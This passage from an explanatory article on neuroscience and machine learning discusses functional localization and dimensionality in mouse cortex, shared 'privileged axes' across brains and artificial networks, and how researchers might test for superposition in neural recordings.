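The recordings also didn't identify the genetic type of each cell. Researchers understood the fly's compass largely because they could study one cell type at a time, and mouse cortex also contains many types. Mixing several orderly types might produce a disorderly population, but only if the types overlap in how they respond to the task. Types with distinct response profiles would have appeared as clumps in the cloud, even without genetic labels. The types may well overlap. Posani and colleagues cite a study of inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex, in which gene activity predicted how a cell's activity changed with the animal's state, and the cells lay along a continuum rather than in sharply separate classes.

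Some models predict that separate groups of neurons would save energy and connections, which is a reason to expect more specialization than the study found. Posani and colleagues reply that the energy saved may be tiny compared with what the brain uses at rest. Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings but not the analysis, thinks a disordered arrangement may take fewer resources, because a growing brain then doesn't have to guide each nerve fibre to a precise target.

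### The argument that dimensionality misleads

In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (The Transmitter, September 2026), the neuroscientist Matthew Perich argues that relying too heavily on one interpretation of dimensionality could hold back the study of the brain. He points out that, contrary to what Posani and colleagues report, many researchers since the early 2000s have found that a few components account for most of the activity in recordings of dozens to hundreds of neurons. These recordings range from the smell system of locusts to the prefrontal cortex of primates. Barrett and Miller (2026) likewise describe the cortex as compressing signals into fewer dimensions and losing detail in the process.

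Some of this conflict is about definitions. An origami crane has an intrinsic dimensionality of 2, because it is folded from a flat sheet, and an embedding dimensionality of 3, because it takes up three-dimensional space. In the fly's compass, a heading is a single angle, so the activity has an intrinsic dimensionality of 1, but the angles form a circle, so its embedding dimensionality is at least 2. Jazayeri and Ostojic had already warned in 2021, in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, that studies define and interpret dimensionality differently.

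Posani and colleagues measured the embedding dimensionality of a set of conditions, whereas many of the low-dimensional results describe how activity changes over time. Both findings can therefore be true of the same neurons, and Posani and colleagues say they would not be surprised to find low-dimensional paths within a single condition in their own data.

Perich's warning still applies to the study, because its two measures give different results. Dimensionality measured by the participation ratio rises from sensory to cognitive regions but never gets much above 5, although 16 conditions allow up to 15. The readout test puts every region close to the maximum. The results differ because a direction with little variance hardly affects the participation ratio but can still be useful to a readout if the noise along it is small. "Always high-dimensional" is therefore accurate only by the readout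 test. The published title replaced the phrase with "highly separable", which describes what the researchers tested more precisely.

The criticism affects the clustering result much less. The silhouette score compares neurons' response profiles directly, so the finding that groups are rare within a region does not depend on measuring dimensionality.

### The scale at which localization works

Whether function is localized in the cortex depends on the scale. Knowing that a neuron is in the somatomotor module rather than the prefrontal one gives some indication of which task variables it probably responds to. Within most regions, the test found no distinct types of neuron, so knowing that two neurons are neighbours doesn't help to classify them. Benjamin Hayden of Baylor College of Medicine, who was not involved in the study, gives the example of weighing up two possible outcomes. His team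 found that a diverse population of neurons does this, whereas neuroscientists have attributed it to a cluster of "value neurons".

Anatomists had drawn the 43 regions on a standard atlas before the study began, so the regions were already available as units. The probes also isolated individual neurons, but only by chance, as in the monkeys.

This study links regions to functions only through correlations between neural activity and the task. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond mainly to whisking, for example, but that does not mean the region controls the whiskers or that the mouse needs the information to do the task. Because the study did not stimulate or silence any part of the brain, its evidence is weaker than the evidence for the face patches or the fly's compass, though it covers far more of the brain.

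The researchers found that neurons within the regions have diverse profiles, and that a simple readout can divide their combined activity in many ways. Except perhaps in a few sensory areas, a region has no ready-made smaller parts to study, so explaining it in more detail means studying patterns across the whole population.

Regions can be matched between mice well enough to pool neurons from more than a hundred sessions, as the whole analysis required, but individual neurons can't be matched this way. Groups of neurons are an intermediate case. Posani and colleagues removed a session's neurons from any group if that session accounted for more than 90% of the group's silhouette score, so the groups in the three sensory regions do not depend on a single recording. If such groups also exist in other regions, a similar check could show whether they are the same across animals.

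## Testing brains and artificial networks for natural axes and superposition

Posani and colleagues could match regions between mice but not individual neurons. If no neuron has a counterpart in another animal, the neurons' axes may be as arbitrary as the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, which an engineer can rotate without changing the model's output. Researchers have recently applied the same test of this possibility to brains and artificial networks. They have also begun to look for superposition in both, with less success.

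### Turning the axes

Common measures of similarity between two systems give the same result however the systems' axes are rotated. One of them, the Procrustes distance, is the mismatch that remains after rotating one system's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible. Two networks can match perfectly by this measure even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that compares networks only by matching individual neurons. For networks of equal size, it finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation between paired neurons' responses to the same images. If the sizes differ, it can split a neuron's match among several partners.

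Researchers tested for special axes by comparing two networks, gradually rotating the axes of one, and measuring the match again at each step. Rotation preserves every distance between activity patterns, so the Procrustes distance stays the same. If the axes are arbitrary, the pairing score should stay about the same too. If it falls, the two networks' original axes were more similar than chance would produce.

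Suppose two networks each have one neuron for curves and one for fur, and the two features vary independently and by the same amount. Each neuron correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other network, so the score is 1. If the first network's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each axis mixes the two features equally, and the best pairing scores 0.71.

Khosla and Williams ran this test on image classifiers. The score fell steadily with rotation, whether the networks differed only in their random starting weights or in their architecture or training images. It fell in both early and late layers. The networks' axes therefore matched better than chance, although far from perfectly. Shared axes can still be hard to interpret, and Khosla and Williams noted that most neurons in hidden layers have no obvious meaning.

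### Cortex, image classifiers and language models

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the test to several kinds of brain data. They found that the axes were consistent across individuals, across artificial networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. They also reported that these axes let a system use fewer active neurons and less wiring, and generalize better under biologically realistic constraints.

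Some brain comparisons use fMRI, so their axes are voxels rather than neurons. If cells with different responses were scattered at random through the cortex, each voxel would average over much the same mixture, and the voxel axes would matter little. Consistent voxel axes therefore suggest that cells with similar responses cluster together, as they do in the face area. With fMRI, the test detects anatomical localization on a scale of millimetres but provides much less evidence about single neurons.

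The choice of measure can also change which network looks most like the brain. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with fMRI recordings from four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. When they predicted each voxel from a weighted sum of a network's units, the scores barely differed between the classifiers or between three visual pathways. With the pairing measure, older convolutional networks matched the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than transformers did, and the classifiers matched this pathway better than the other two. Khosla and Williams preferred the second result partly because it agreed with what neuroscientists expected, but that agreement is weak evidence that the pairing measure is better.

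Language models show a smaller effect. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the residual streams of 12 models. They matched each unit in another model, or each voxel in the brain's language areas, with the single stream coordinate that best correlated with it. They chose the matches on some sentences and scored them on others. The average correlations were as follows:

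| Compared with | Original axes | Randomly rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Human fMRI, first set of sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Human fMRI, second set of sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. Rotation lowered the match in all 12 pairs of language models and for all 12 models in both fMRI comparisons. It also lowered the match with linguistic properties such as grammaticality and how pleasant a word's meaning is.

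The researchers then searched for the rotation that gave the best possible match. This rotation matched models and linguistic properties much better than the original axes did, and matched the brain somewhat better. They therefore call the stream's axes "partially canonical". Vision networks and sensory cortex come much closer to their best possible match. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more mixing because the same activity has to carry grammar, meaning and context.

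A similar difference may exist within the cortex. A random rotation makes each axis a mixture of many neurons, and such mixtures tend to form a smooth cloud without clusters. The neurons in most regions of mouse cortex, especially cognitive regions, already look much like this, so rotating their axes might not lower a match much.

### Where shared axes come from

The function that each neuron applies to its input is one likely source of natural axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* explained why such a function favors features that line up with neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this directly by replacing the usual functions with ones that singled out different directions. After training, activity clustered around the new directions rather than the individual neurons' axes.

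Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether shared axes also help a network perform its task. They trained 180 networks to classify small photographs. For each of nine layers across two architectures, ten networks also had to match the axes of a reference network at that layer, and ten had to avoid them. The networks that matched the reference classified more accurately in every case, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

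The researchers took this as evidence that good axes improve performance, but other explanations are possible. If the reference network already classified well, imitating it would provide extra information about the task. The alignment measure also depends on the geometry of the whole population, so a network could avoid matching the reference by distorting useful geometry as well as by turning its axes. A cleaner experiment would hold the geometry fixed and vary only the axes.

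Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that shared axes are unavoidable under certain conditions. They started from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it should be more alike. Their first theorem applies when the activity of two networks can be matched by taking weighted sums and adding constants, both just before one layer's nonlinear function and just before the next layer's. Every neuron used for the task in one network must then have a counterpart in the other with the same response, apart from scale.

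Two networks with two ReLU neurons each show why. In the first, the neurons' summed inputs are z₁ and z₂. In the second, they are the same inputs rotated by 45 degrees. Before the ReLU, weighted sums can convert either network's activity into the other's. The ReLU then bends each neuron's output where its input crosses zero. These bends lie along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 in the first network and along the diagonals in the second. No weighted sum of outputs that bend along the diagonals can produce one that bends only along z₁ = 0. So if weighted sums can still convert between two networks' activity after the ReLU, the networks must have the same bends and therefore the same axes.

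The theorem measures a task's difficulty by the number of neurons a layer needs. If a layer has 100 neurons and no network of that design could do the task with fewer than 80, at least 80% of the layer's axes must match. A second theorem shows that if two networks match at the output and have no redundant neurons, their axes almost always match in every earlier layer too.

Real networks often have redundant neurons, and brains probably do too. Yamins and Nayebi describe this redundancy as a key point for future work. They also discuss image classifiers trained from different random starts, whose activity nearly matched before each nonlinear function but diverged after it. A ReLU would have preserved the match if every neuron had an exact counterpart, so the divergence is evidence that the classifiers' axes only partly matched.

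Evidence on the role of the task is mixed. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, reduced the representations of 162 vision models to a small number of dimensions and checked which recurred across models. Differences in training goal and performance did not explain which dimensions became universal, although an explanation based on task difficulty suggests they should. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the dimensions were derived from similarities between objects and are not neurons. Models with more of the universal dimensions better predicted activity in the macaque's inferotemporal cortex, where the face patches are.

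The theorem covers a transformer's MLP neurons but not the coordinates of its residual stream, so it can't explain the small effect that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream. During training, the advantage of the original axes grew from about 0.003, which was not clearly different from zero, to 0.014. They suspect that the Adam optimizer causes the effect. If Adam makes a stream coordinate receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons, the coordinate may respond much as those neurons do.

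### How much brains and networks share

The axes that brains and artificial networks share may account for only a small part of what each represents. Chen and Bonner (2025) found in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that reducing a vision network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain activity. This could mean that brains and networks share a small core of dimensions, or that the similarity measure is insensitive to most of what they represent.

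In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) favours a combination of the two. The measure that Chen and Bonner used gives most weight to directions in which activity varies a lot, so it is barely affected by the many directions in which activity varies little. Networks explain only about half the variance of neurons in high-level visual cortex, and that figure has hardly improved in ten years. Mineault also describes Muzellec and Kar's finding that it is harder to predict network units from brain activity than to predict brain activity from network units. The networks therefore seem to represent some things that the recorded neurons do not.

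### Undoing superposition before comparing

Two systems with identical features can also look different because their neurons combine those features differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of one network whose neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and another whose neurons combine features 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Even the best-matched neurons from the two networks share only one of their two features. If the features are independent and equally strong, the correlation between those neurons is 0.5.

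Longon and colleagues first tested this on small networks that had to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different random starts, then trained a separate sparse dictionary for each network. Comparing dictionary features instead of neurons greatly improved the match between the two 16-neuron networks and between the two 32-neuron networks. It worsened the match between the two 8-neuron networks, perhaps because they had fewer stored features in common.

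Longon and colleagues then compared pairs of large image classifiers that differed only in their random starts, using a vision transformer and the convolutional network ResNet50. Dictionaries improved the match for both architectures in the deeper layer tested. In the middle layer, they improved it for the vision transformer but reduced it for ResNet50. The researchers suggest that the features in ResNet50's middle layer were already fairly separate, so the dictionary's errors lowered the match more than separating the features raised it.

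Finally, they used weighted sums of network activity to predict fMRI responses in people's visual cortex. Dictionary features predicted the responses 13.9% better than neurons did for ResNet50 and 3.5% better for the transformer. These figures come from one person, and the results for three others were similar.

This evidence concerns superposition only in the networks. Longon and colleagues had too little brain data to train a reliable dictionary, so they applied dictionaries only to the networks, and they say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition at all. The evidence for the networks is indirect, because a trained dictionary might create useful new features instead of separating existing ones. Comparisons with randomly initialized dictionaries helped to rule out a different explanation, that the result came from the larger number of features.

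When Longon and colleagues used dictionary features from one network to predict dictionary features in another, the predictions were usually worse than when they predicted neurons from neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest interpretation, because the task should have become easier if both dictionaries had recovered the same underlying features. The researchers suspect that the errors of two imperfect dictionaries added up.

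Superposition doesn't rule out shared axes. Longon and colleagues point out that different networks could converge on similar mixtures of features, and then their neurons would match even though no neuron represented a single feature.

### Sparse dictionaries for neural recordings

Neuroscientists have fitted sparse dictionaries directly to recordings, usually to separate overlapping responses. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method called DUNL that treats a neuron's activity as a sum of a few typical response shapes, each of which can vary in timing and strength. If a neuron gives one response to any striking event and a slower one to a valuable event, DUNL can estimate how much of each was present on a single trial.

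Ba and colleagues used DUNL to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for salience (how striking an event is) and one for value. They also applied it to neurons in the olfactory cortex and to neurons in the thalamus that respond to whisker movements. Ba describes these neurons as encoding concepts "in superposition", but finding two components in one neuron is only evidence of mixed selectivity. Two dopamine neurons with different mixtures could carry both components without superposition. Ba also asks whether the components that such methods find are the true ones. This doubt is reasonable because dictionaries trained with different seeds disagree.

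Other researchers have looked for components across a population of neurons. In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) found that sparse components distinguished the brain's visual pathways more clearly than the usual measures of population geometry. Earlier, Klindt and colleagues found that weighted combinations of neurons represented more coherent visual features, on average, than single neurons, both in artificial networks and in brain recordings. These results suggest that neurons are not always the best units of description. But the same results would arise without superposition if there were fewer features than neurons and the features were not aligned with the neurons' axes.

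Some neurons in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway, resemble the smallest toy model of superposition, in which two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells whose activity rises as an image approaches one extreme and falls as it approaches another. But V4 has many neurons, so it may have enough dimensions to represent the two extremes separately.

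### Features that interfere in monkeys

Interference is easier to look for than a surplus of features. In *Nature Neuroscience* in September 2026, Cheng Xue and Marlene Cohen reported a study in which more than 200 people, two monkeys and an artificial network performed the same task. *Your brain doesn't run out of room* (Hunterton, 2026) describes the task. A striped circle changed in both stripe width and rotation, and the viewer had to report the change in whichever feature currently counted. Nobody told the viewer which feature that was, and it sometimes switched without warning, so the viewer had to infer it from whether recent answers had been correct.

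People and monkeys were less accurate when they were unsure which feature was relevant, but the network trained to give correct answers was not. Xue and Cohen trained a second network to copy the monkeys' choices, including their mistakes, and it showed the same loss of accuracy. In both this network and recordings from the monkeys, uncertainty strengthened the representation of the irrelevant feature and made the codes for the two features harder to separate. Mild electrical stimulation of the monkeys' visual cortex increased interference between the features most when uncertainty was high.

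This is good evidence that one feature can disturb the reading of another in the cortex. It isn't evidence of superposition, because a population of many neurons can represent two features without overlap. The interference also changed with the animal's uncertainty, whereas a shortage of dimensions would cause some overlap however certain the animal was. The artificial network's success shows that the task doesn't require interference.

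*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports that human participants whose brain activity kept two tasks more separate were also less influenced by the irrelevant task in their judgements. The correlations in three brain regions ranged from 0.27 to 0.38. Researchers can therefore relate interference in neural activity to errors in behaviour, and could look for superposition the same way if they had a long enough list of features.

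### What would count as superposition in a brain

To show that a piece of tissue uses superposition, researchers would need evidence of four things:

1. They can read each feature separately from the same population of neurons, to a stated accuracy.
2. Each feature is absent most of the time.
3. There are more such features than neurons in the whole population that represents them.
4. Features interfere in a predictable way, so that a reading of an absent feature is most wrong when the features that overlap with it are present.

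To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to show that each feature can vary while the others stay the same, and ideally that changing the neurons' activity along a feature's direction affects behaviour. Decoding many things from a population is not enough. Posani and colleagues, for example, could decode most of the ways they tried of splitting a region's activity patterns into two groups, but these were different groupings of the same 16 or fewer patterns, so they don't count as separate features.

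### Why present recordings cannot count the features

Experimenters usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a region, so they can't compare its number of features with its number of neurons. If they could read 2,000 features from 1,000 recorded cells in a population of a million, the tissue would still have far more neurons than known features. The recorded cells would appear to be in superposition only because the experimenters had left out the rest.

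A small sample also creates overlaps that don't exist in the full population. If two features have random directions that are at right angles across a million neurons, they will typically overlap by about 0.1 in a sample of 100 neurons. Even random directions that weren't chosen to be at right angles would overlap by only about 0.001 in the full population. A researcher who measured 0.1 could easily mistake this sampling effect for crowding. Noise in the neurons' responses makes small overlaps even harder to measure.

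The second problem is that experiments vary too few things. Rigotti and colleagues' recordings covered only 24 conditions, and Xue and Cohen varied two visual features. Even a much larger set of images contains few examples of anything rare. Shi, Bi and colleagues showed their macaques about 2,400 images, so a feature present in one image in 1,000 would have appeared only two or three times. In the fMRI dataset that Longon and colleagues used, each person saw 10,000 images, so such a feature would have appeared about ten times, but each voxel combined the activity of a huge number of cells.

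Standard analyses can make rare features even harder to find. Many keep only the directions in which activity varies most, and a feature that is usually absent contributes little to the total variation. *Representation Biases* warns that variance can be a poor guide to a feature's importance, because networks represent some features much more strongly than others.

If neurons change their code partway through a response, as face cells do, a population could represent more features than it has neurons over the whole response without representing them all at once. A fair test would have to compare the number of features with the number of neurons within the same short interval.

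The first problem would be easier in the worm *C. elegans*, because recording nearly all of its few hundred neurons is realistic. But researchers would still have to find several hundred features that the worm represents separately and that are each absent most of the time.
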